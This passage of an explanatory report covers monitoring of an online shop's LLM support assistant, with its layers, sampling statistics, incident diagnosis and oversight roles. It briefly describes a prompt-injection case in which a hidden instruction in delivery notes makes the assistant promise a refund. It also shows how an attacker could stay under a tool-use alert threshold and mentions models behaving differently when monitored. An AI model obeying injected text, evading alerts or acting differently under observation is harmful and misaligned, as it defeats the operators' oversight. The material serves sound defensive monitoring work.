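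Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. For example, they discuss the shortage of known right answers under functionality but the production of high-quality outputs under human factors, so a wrong answer such as the stale returns policy could go in either category.

Naveed and colleagues record the location of each monitoring method separately from the property it measures. Five locations and 15 properties make 75 possible combinations, but their mapping uses only 18. Fourteen of the properties appear at a single location. Operational performance appears at four, because engineers can measure delays, errors and costs in the model, the agent, the servers or the application.

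The mapping should probably have more entries. It lists safety and fairness only under inference, but Naveed and colleagues describe safety as something to monitor in agents. For fairness, they give the example of a recommendation system whose accuracy stays stable while results for a protected group get worse, a failure that monitoring the application can reveal but measurements of the model miss.

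The case for dividing monitoring by ability is that one language model uses the same abilities in many tasks. In a hypothetical example from Kellogg and colleagues, a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely to stand out. Grouping the tasks shows that the omissions happen when the input is too long, and a single fix helps all three.

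Suppose each of the three tasks produces 2,000 documents a month, and the share with an omission rises from 1% to 1.5% in all of them. The z-score is 1.4 for each task, below the usual threshold of 1.96, but 2.5 for the three together. Grouping can also hide a fault. If the share doubles from 1% to 2% in one task and stays the same in the others, the z-score is 2.6 for that task alone and 1.7 for the group. The hospital would need to look at the results for each task and for the group.

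Kellogg and colleagues also list nine qualities to measure for these abilities, and each of the three layers covers at least one of them. Cost and delay are operational, drift in the inputs is behavioural, and factual accuracy is semantic.

Lin and Zhang count monitoring itself as one of the layers that can fail. It can stop without notice, miss a gradual change, or raise so many false alarms that people ignore it. In one of their examples, a building's monitoring logs stop after a software update, so ventilation faults go unseen. If the shop's judge model stopped running, its flags would fall from 6,500 a day to zero, which might be mistaken for an improvement. The shop can use the same three layers to monitor the judge, by checking whether it is running, whether it flags about as many answers as usual, and whether it still grades known examples correctly.

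### Four cases that are hard to place

Some problems at the shop would be difficult to classify:

- **Manipulated input:** An attacker hides an instruction in the delivery notes for an order. The lookup returns the notes, and the assistant obeys the instruction and promises a refund.
- **Unfair results:** The assistant gives a wrong answer in 1.5% of English conversations and 6.5% of Spanish ones.
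- **A misunderstood answer:** The assistant correctly says that boots must arrive back within 14 days, but many customers think they only have to post them by then.
- **Harm to the business:** The assistant correctly tells customers that the boots will be 30% cheaper next week, so they wait for the sale.

The table shows where each case fits best. Some placements are debatable, because the schemes' definitions don't settle them.

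| Case | Three layers | By purpose | By location | By ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated input | Any layer | Security | Inference or agent | Enforcing safety rules |
| Unfair results | Any layer, with groups measured separately | Functionality or large-scale impacts | Inference or application | Any ability |
| Misunderstood answer | None | Human factors | Application | Answering questions |
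| Harm to the business | None, unless the answer breaks a rule | No clear place | Application | No clear place |

An average error rate can hide unfair results. If 90% of the shop's conversations are in English, with an error rate of 1.5%, and the rest are in Spanish, with an error rate of 6.5%, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 6.5% = 2%, the same as on a normal day. A random sample of 200 conversations would include about 20 in Spanish, with one or two errors among them. To find the difference reliably, the shop has to sample more Spanish conversations and calculate their error rate separately.

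Kellogg and colleagues measure equity by comparing other measurements across groups. This works at any layer, since Spanish-speaking customers might also wait longer or get more refusals. Unfairness therefore doesn't need its own layer, but an operator who asks only the three standard questions could easily forget to compare groups. Rao and colleagues include harm to particular groups under large-scale impacts, but a fault in one shop's Spanish replies doesn't fit well there.

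All three layers would miss the misunderstood answer because they measure the system, which answered correctly, promptly and in its usual way. To find the problem, the shop would have to study its customers, perhaps by asking what deadline they understood or by counting parcels that arrive a day or two late. However, a participant in the NIST workshops warned that people are likely to ignore pop-up surveys, or to answer them only if they are unhappy.

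The shop could widen its definition of "correct" to include what customers understand, but then it could no longer show that a reply is correct just by comparing it with the policy. The remedy may not involve changing the model. Kellogg and colleagues suggest better interfaces and user training for problems in how people work with a model.

The answer about the sale may not be a fault. If the shop has told the assistant not to announce sales early, the answer breaks a rule and a semantic check can catch it. Otherwise the assistant has done what the shop asked, and the shop has to decide whether to change its instructions or accept the lost revenue. The loss would also be hard to measure, because revenue rises and falls for many other reasons. Ten of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed report that it is difficult to link technical measurements to business results, and only three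 offer even partial help.

### Whether manipulation needs a fourth layer

The four measurements in the contextual layer of *Detection, Response, and the Illusion of Control* are meant to detect unusual inputs, known attack patterns, data sources that return unexpected content, and tampering with retrieved text. The extra layer makes sense given Munib Shah's work. In the book's *Preface*, he describes security teams asking for reviews of their AI defences.

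However, these measurements use the same kinds of comparison as the other three layers. Finding unusual inputs requires a baseline, matching attack patterns requires a fixed rule, and verifying a source requires a trusted reference. The contextual layer differs in that it applies these comparisons to the system's inputs and is meant to detect a particular cause, an attack.

A measurement often can't show what caused a problem. Suppose an attacker changes the returns passage in the search index from 14 days to 30. The assistant then gives the same wrong answer as it would from an outdated index, and a comparison with the live policy page shows the same mismatch. The chapter lists manipulated context as one of six possible causes of biased outputs, along with others such as biased training data and changes in the population. If manipulation gets a layer because it is a cause, outdated documents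 and software bugs should have layers too.

Manipulation can also show up at any of the three layers. A flood of very long messages slows the service, a hidden instruction to repeat lookups changes the pattern of tool use, and an altered passage makes answers wrong.

A stronger reason to treat manipulation separately is that attackers adapt to stay below an alert's limit, whereas an ordinary software bug would stay below it only by luck. The shop's alert goes off when more than 35% of conversations use the order-lookup tool. On a normal day, 30,000 of 100,000 conversations use it. An attacker who knows the limit could add about 7,690 conversations with a lookup without setting off the alert, because (30,000 + 7,690) ÷ (100,000 + 7,690) is just under 35%.

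The model itself may adapt too. In their discussion of security, Rao and colleagues include models that behave differently when monitored, which could make readings at all three layers misleading. These are good reasons to employ security specialists and test monitors with simulated attacks. But the specialists would still compare measurements with limits, baselines and references, so manipulation fits better as a possible cause to investigate at every layer than as a separate layer.

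### Three layers or a grid

The best case for three layers is that each needs different evidence and skills. As *Detection, Response, and the Illusion of Control* points out, operational monitoring uses infrastructure data, behavioural monitoring needs statistics, and semantic monitoring needs knowledge of the subject. A manager can ask the three questions without knowing how the system is built, and quickly learn whether anybody is checking the answers. The questions also stay the same if the shop replaces its search index or changes its model supplier.

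The best argument for a grid of location by property is that it shows which parts of a system nobody is watching and helps engineers find where a fault began. None of the sources Naveed and colleagues reviewed covers monitoring at all five locations, and only eight cover four. The most common difficulty, reported in 31 sources, is working out which component caused a problem.

The shop could combine the two schemes by making each kind of comparison at each location. For the support assistant, the grid might look like this.

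| Location | Technical limit | Baseline | Reference for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search index | Did the last rebuild finish? | Has the number of passages changed? | Do the passages match the live policy pages? |
| Model | Do tokens arrive fast enough? | Has the refusal rate changed? | Do replies match the retrieved passages? |
| Tool calls | Did the order lookup time out? | Has the share of conversations with a lookup changed? | Did the assistant look up the right order? |
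| Servers | Is there spare capacity? | Has traffic changed? | None, because servers don't answer questions |
| Chat window | Did the reply appear? | Do more customers ask for a human? | Does the displayed reply match the live policy? |

The columns don't match the three layers perfectly. Traffic is an operational measurement, for example, even when an alarm compares it with a baseline.

When the returns policy is out of date, the search index and the chat window fail their checks in the last column. The model passes because it repeats the retrieved passage accurately. An engineer who sees all three results would look at the index first, but one who knows only that the semantic layer is unhealthy would have to examine every component.

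The grid has 14 checks to set up and maintain, and the shop can't do all of them itself if its supplier runs the model's servers. Three questions are therefore a better starting point for a small team. The full grid is more likely to be worth the work when a system has many components managed by different teams.

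## Using the layers together to find and fix a fault

An engineer with a full grid of checks would soon look at the search index, but the support assistant's engineers are more likely to start with one failed test question and have to work back to the cause.

### From a failed question to an old page

Suppose the 14-day returns limit takes effect on a Monday, and the employee who edits the policy page also updates the answer key for the nightly test. That night the assistant answers that customers have 30 days to return boots, so it fails that question.

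One newly failing question hardly changes the total score. With 200 questions and a usual error rate of 2%, about four fail on an ordinary night, so a fifth failure wouldn't stand out. The alarm should therefore track each question separately, and software should repeat a newly failed question before alerting anyone. If the assistant got a given question wrong at random 2% of the time, five failures in a row would happen about three times in a billion.

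The engineer first checks the answer key, because the key changed on Monday and the assistant didn't. The live policy page lists 14 days, so the key is right.

Next, the engineer gathers traces from 50 of Monday's conversations about returns. Every search and model call succeeded at normal speed, which makes a technical failure unlikely. The replies are about as long as last week's, and the assistant used the same tools, so a recent software change is an unlikely cause too. All 50 traces contain the same passage from the index.

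The engineer can now separate retrieval from generation by comparing the passage with the live policy page, and the reply with the passage.

| | Reply matches the passage | Reply contradicts the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Passage matches the live policy | No fault found | The model misread a good passage |
| Passage contradicts the live policy | The search supplied bad information | Both went wrong, though the reply may be right by luck |

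All 50 conversations belong in the bottom left cell. As a further test, the engineer pastes the new policy into the prompt by hand, and the model answers "14 days". Replacing or retraining the model would therefore not fix the fault.

The index might contain both versions of the page and rank the old one first, or it might contain only the old one. A search for the new wording finds nothing, and the timestamps show that the last rebuild ran before Monday's edit.

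This method works only if the shop stores the question, passage and reply together in each trace. Naveed and colleagues recommend using identifiers to trace a request further, from data preparation to the eventual outcome. The shop could then link a conversation to a parcel the warehouse later rejects.

### Repairing the index and finding the customers

Until the rebuild finishes, the engineer can have the assistant answer questions about returns with a link to the live page. Afterwards, the engineer should confirm that the old passage is gone, because a rebuild that only adds pages would leave both limits in the index. The engineer should then rerun all 200 test questions, since the rebuild could have damaged answers on other topics. To prevent a repeat, the shop can set the index to rebuild automatically after every page edit.

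If the repair takes until Tuesday night, about 10,000 conversations will have included the wrong answer. The shop should search for them by the old passage's identifier rather than the words "30 days", because some replies will have said "a month", or just "yes" to a customer who asked about returning boots after three weeks.

Contacting the customers is harder. A question about the returns window doesn't need an order lookup, so the trace may not show who asked it. If 60% of these customers were logged in, the shop can write to about 6,000 of them. It can't identify the other 4,000, but it could accept returns for 30 days on everything bought before the repair.

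### A tool-use alarm with a harmless cause

On another day, the share of conversations with an order lookup reaches 45% by noon, well above the shop's 35% limit. The lookups are succeeding, and the number per conversation is normal, so the assistant isn't stuck in a loop. The assistant looks up orders as often as before for each type of question, but parcel questions have risen from 25% to 42% of conversations. They have risen because a courier's drivers are on strike, according to its website.

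It is too early to dismiss the alarm, because the order database may contain delivery dates from before the strike. If so, the assistant is accurately repeating outdated information, as it did with the returns policy. A fixed rule can check this by comparing every date the assistant quotes with the courier's latest estimate. If they all match, the alarm can be dismissed.

The engineer should record the cause and leave data from the strike out of the baseline, so that the return to 30% doesn't raise another alarm. They should also check that the order database can handle 50% more lookups.

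### A measurement plan for the support assistant

The shop can afford to time every request, but it can't have people read every reply. A reasonable plan would be:

| Layer | What the shop examines | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Every request | Errors, delays, cost and the age of the search index |
| Behavioural | Hourly totals | Lookups, refusals, reply length, language and number of steps |
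| Semantic | 200 test questions a night; 200 random conversations and 100 extra risky ones a day | Replies against the live policy and order records |

The hourly lookup share is only reliable when there are enough conversations. In an average hour with 4,200 conversations, the standard error of a 30% share is about 0.7 percentage points, so chance alone would almost never push it outside the shop's limits of 25% and 35%. In a quiet hour with 200 conversations, the standard error is 3.2 points, and chance would push the share outside the limits about one time in eight. The shop could combine quiet hours until it has at least 2,000 conversations and compare them with the same hours in earlier weeks.

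Naveed and colleagues suggest giving priority in the extra semantic checks to high-risk decisions, uncertain cases and cases where monitors disagree. The shop could also prioritise questions about any policy page edited in the past week. On the Monday of the policy change, every conversation about the returns window in that group would contain a wrong answer, so a reviewer would notice the fault after reading a few of them.

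Adding extra risky conversations to the review sample makes the overall error rate look too high unless the shop corrects for it. Suppose 10,000 of the day's conversations are risky and 11% of them have a wrong answer, as do 1% of the other 90,000. The total is 1,100 + 900 = 2,000 wrong answers, or 2%. The random sample of 200 contains about 20 risky conversations and 180 others, and the extra 100 bring the risky ones to 120. Reviewers should find about 13.2 errors among the risky conversations and 1.8 among the others. Dividing these 15 errors by 300 conversations gives an error rate of 5%, two and a half times the true rate.

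The remedy is to weight each group by its share of traffic:

overall error rate = Σ (group's share of traffic × error rate in the group's sample)

For the shop, this is 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%. In this calculation, each risky conversation a reviewer reads represents about 83 conversations, and each of the others represents 500.

The extra reviews also reduce the margin of error for the overall rate from about 1.9 percentage points with the random sample alone to about 1.4, and for the risky group from about 14 points to 6.

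Weighting works only if software picks the extra cases at random from a defined group. Conversations that a reviewer picks because they look interesting may reveal new faults, but nobody knows how many others each one represents. The shop also can't drop the random sample, because reviewers would then never see the 900 daily errors outside the risky group.

### Gradual rollout

Releasing a change gradually limits the harm it can do. Suppose a new model version would raise the error rate from 2% to 7%, causing 5,000 extra wrong answers a day if every customer got it at once. Releasing it to a random 10% of customers first would reduce that to 500.

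Each stage should last long enough to provide useful evidence. An hour at 1% of traffic produces about 42 conversations, which may reveal a crash but little else. A day at 1% produces 1,000, enough to detect a change of five percentage points in tool use. Reviewers need to read about 270 answers per version to distinguish an error rate of 7% from one of 2%, according to the sample-size formula used earlier. At three minutes each, that takes 13.5 hours per version, so the shop should stay at 10% of traffic until the reviewers have finished.

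Running both versions on the same days also makes the comparison fairer, because something like a courier strike would affect both. But gradual rollout protects only against changes the shop controls. The new returns policy applied to everyone at once, and the assistant hadn't changed.

### Who responds to an alarm

The stale policy arose because nobody was responsible for making sure the search index matched the policy page. One employee kept the page up to date, and the engineers kept the index running.

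In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that human oversight has to be deliberate, with named people who have the training and authority to act. They distinguish between overseeing individual outputs as they happen, overseeing the system's performance over time, and enforcing legal and contractual duties. At the shop, a support agent might correct one reply, an engineer might repair the index, and a compliance officer might decide what the shop owes customers who relied on the wrong answer. The framework came from discussions at a research seminar, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that this arrangement works.

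Gaube and colleagues also warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. An engineer who gets an alert at 2 a.m. shouldn't have to wait for the policy team to wake up before stopping the wrong answers. The shop could agree on the first steps in advance:

| Alarm | Who responds | What they can do immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Technical errors are using up the error budget | On-call engineer | Restart the service or undo the latest release |
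| Lookup share is outside its limits | An engineer, the same day | Pause any rollout and compare question types |
| A known-answer question fails five times | On-call engineer, then the policy team | Replace answers on that topic with a link |
| Reviewers find more wrong answers than usual | Head of support | Send the affected topic to human staff |
| A monitor stops reporting | On-call engineer | Pause rollouts until it works again |

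Alerts caused by the same fault should reach the engineer as one message. A database outage can increase errors, refusals and step counts at once, and three separate alerts would slow the response. Problems with alert quality or thresholds appear in 15 of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed. They conclude that adding monitors, or making them more sensitive, often gives engineers more to investigate without improving the response.

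### Checking that the monitors still run

A monitor that has stopped working raises no alarms, so a faulty system can appear healthy. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) describes a monitoring system that combines many measurements of AI agents into a health score. During one severe fault, an agent's score stayed low for three hours, and then the monitoring system stopped collecting data for 69.9 hours.

To catch such gaps, each of the shop's monitors could report every hour how many conversations it has processed. A separate program, on different servers, would raise an alarm if a report were missing or the count were far below the actual traffic. The count matters because a judge model can be running normally but receive only a tenth of the replies it should.

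The shop can check that the judge still recognises errors by adding anchors, the human-labelled answers introduced earlier, to its queue. If the shop adds 20 wrong replies each day, a judge that catches 80% of errors should flag about 16 of them, and would flag fewer than 12 on only about one day in 100. After the returns policy changes, the wrong replies should include some that give the old limit of "30 days". A judge that still uses the old policy will pass them, which reveals the problem even if its total number of flags looks normal.

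Naveed and colleagues recommend testing monitors on past incidents or deliberately introduced faults before relying on them. The shop could keep a copy of the stale index and use it in a test environment to confirm that the known-answer alarm still goes off. Naveed and colleagues also advise reviewing baselines and thresholds whenever a model, prompt, tool or policy changes.

### What is known about effectiveness

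There is little published evidence on how well monitoring works in live systems. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present an approach or tool. Of these, 45 report no formal evaluation and 24 report an offline or controlled one (22 used datasets and two were user studies). Only nine report an evaluation in a live system, six by industry practitioners and three by academics.

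The live evaluations cited in the review cover very different systems:

- A framework for using machine learning in public policy.
- Data Sentinel, which checks the data that a system uses.
- AlerTiger, which monitors the health of AI models at LinkedIn.
- Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against attempts to get around a model's safety rules.

The review records how researchers tested these systems but not how many faults the systems caught or missed, so it shows that live tests exist but not whether the monitors worked well. Constitutional Classifiers is the only one of the four built for generative AI, and it blocks dangerous content, which is a different task from checking whether a shop's answers are true.

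Most of the 45 unevaluated approaches are past the early prototype stage. The review included only approaches that practitioners had developed or used, or that had evidence of real deployment, and 42 of the 45 come from outside the academic literature, mainly from the websites of monitoring tools. Sentry, for example, reports that incidents are resolved 20% to 30% faster with its product. That figure could be accurate, but without a controlled comparison it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the tool. The lack of an evaluation doesn't mean that a tool fails, either.

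### A framework for predicting agents' reliability

Liu claims, more ambitiously, that monitoring can predict a decline in agents' reliability hours in advance. Liu's framework combines 20 signals, including delays, tool use and the consistency of outputs, into a "Trust Margin" from 0 to 100, and forecasts that score eight hours ahead. Liu tested it for 15 days on six agents in production. The best forecasting method was off by 1.2 points on average, and 99.65% of forecasts were within 10 points of the actual score.

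These results are less impressive than they sound, because the score rarely changed much. It averaged 86.8, with a standard deviation of 2.9. If the scores followed a bell curve, always predicting 86.8 would be off by about 2.3 points on average, and by less than 10 points more than 99.9% of the time. The best method also predicted the direction of change correctly 76.8% of the time, but Liu reports that the score fell in 76.8% of cases, so always predicting a fall would apparently do just as well.

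A bigger problem is that Liu compares the forecasts with later values of the same score, not with judgements of whether the agents' work was correct. The score can be predictable without being a good measure of correctness. Based on engineering judgement, Liu gives infrastructure and the orderliness of the system's operation together 60% of the score's weight, and output quality 25%. If the score is a simple weighted average, a 20-point fall in output quality alone lowers it by only 5 points. The stale returns policy might not lower it at all, because the assistant's wrong answers are consistent and coherent.

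The paper counts two, four or nine periods of degradation in different places, partly because it uses different thresholds. Where it counts four, it reports that the framework detected all of them. But it defines degradation as a fall in the framework's own score, so this result doesn't show whether the framework can detect faults that leave the score unchanged.

A memory leak in a service that several agents shared provides better evidence. The framework detected a simultaneous fall in the agents' scores after about 16 minutes, while staff took 47 minutes to detect and diagnose the problem. This is one incident, and the two times are not directly comparable because the staff's time includes finding the cause. The leak also caused delays and timeouts, which an ordinary operational alarm could have detected.

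In controlled tests, Liu introduced five types of fault, including contaminated context and drifting model output, and the score fell by 6.8 to 18.2 points. The framework can therefore respond to more than server problems. To show that it predicts wrong answers, Liu would need to compare its warnings with independently checked outputs, including outputs from periods without a warning.

### Costs and objections from NIST's workshops

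Participants in NIST's 2025 workshops described many obstacles to monitoring. Rao and colleagues quote them anonymously from notes, so their report shows what practitioners find difficult but not how common each problem is.

Reviewing a system's logs can invade users' privacy. Some monitoring tools release only aggregated results, while others keep the data inside the organisation and rely on its other safeguards. Aggregation protects customers better, but the shop would know only that 10,000 conversations included the wrong returns limit, not which customers to contact. As a compromise, it could delete conversation text after two weeks and keep only account numbers and passage identifiers for another month or two. Removing names would not make these records anonymous, because times and details of activity can still identify people.

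Reviewers' time is another obstacle. The shop's 300 daily reviews take 15 hours, or about two full-time jobs. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of AI systems. This is a much bigger problem if a person has to approve every answer. At three minutes per conversation, the shop would need 625 people working eight hours a day to review all 100,000 daily conversations. Measuring an error rate takes far fewer reviews, because the margin of error depends on the number of conversations reviewed and hardly at all on the amount of traffic. A random sample of 200 is about as informative for a million conversations a day as for 100,000.

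Participants also said it was unclear what to do once a monitor finds an anomaly, and who could act on it. Naveed and colleagues propose a catalogue that matches causes with responses, such as undoing a release, switching to a backup model or repairing a data source. Software would at first only recommend a response, then carry it out with a person's approval, and act alone only after proving reliable. The automated responses in the sources they reviewed are mostly filters that block outputs and systems that retrain models. Neither would have fixed the returns answers, because "30 days" contains nothing a filter would block and retraining doesn't update a search index.

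Some obstacles have more to do with money and staff. One participant said that companies have no incentive to build monitoring unless customers want to pay for it. Another warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 14 sources offer technical ways to reduce the cost, such as using smaller judge models or checking only a sample of traffic. The sources offer less help with organisational problems. Thirty report unclear responsibilities or missing skills, and ten offer partial remedies, such as simpler dashboards and better documentation.
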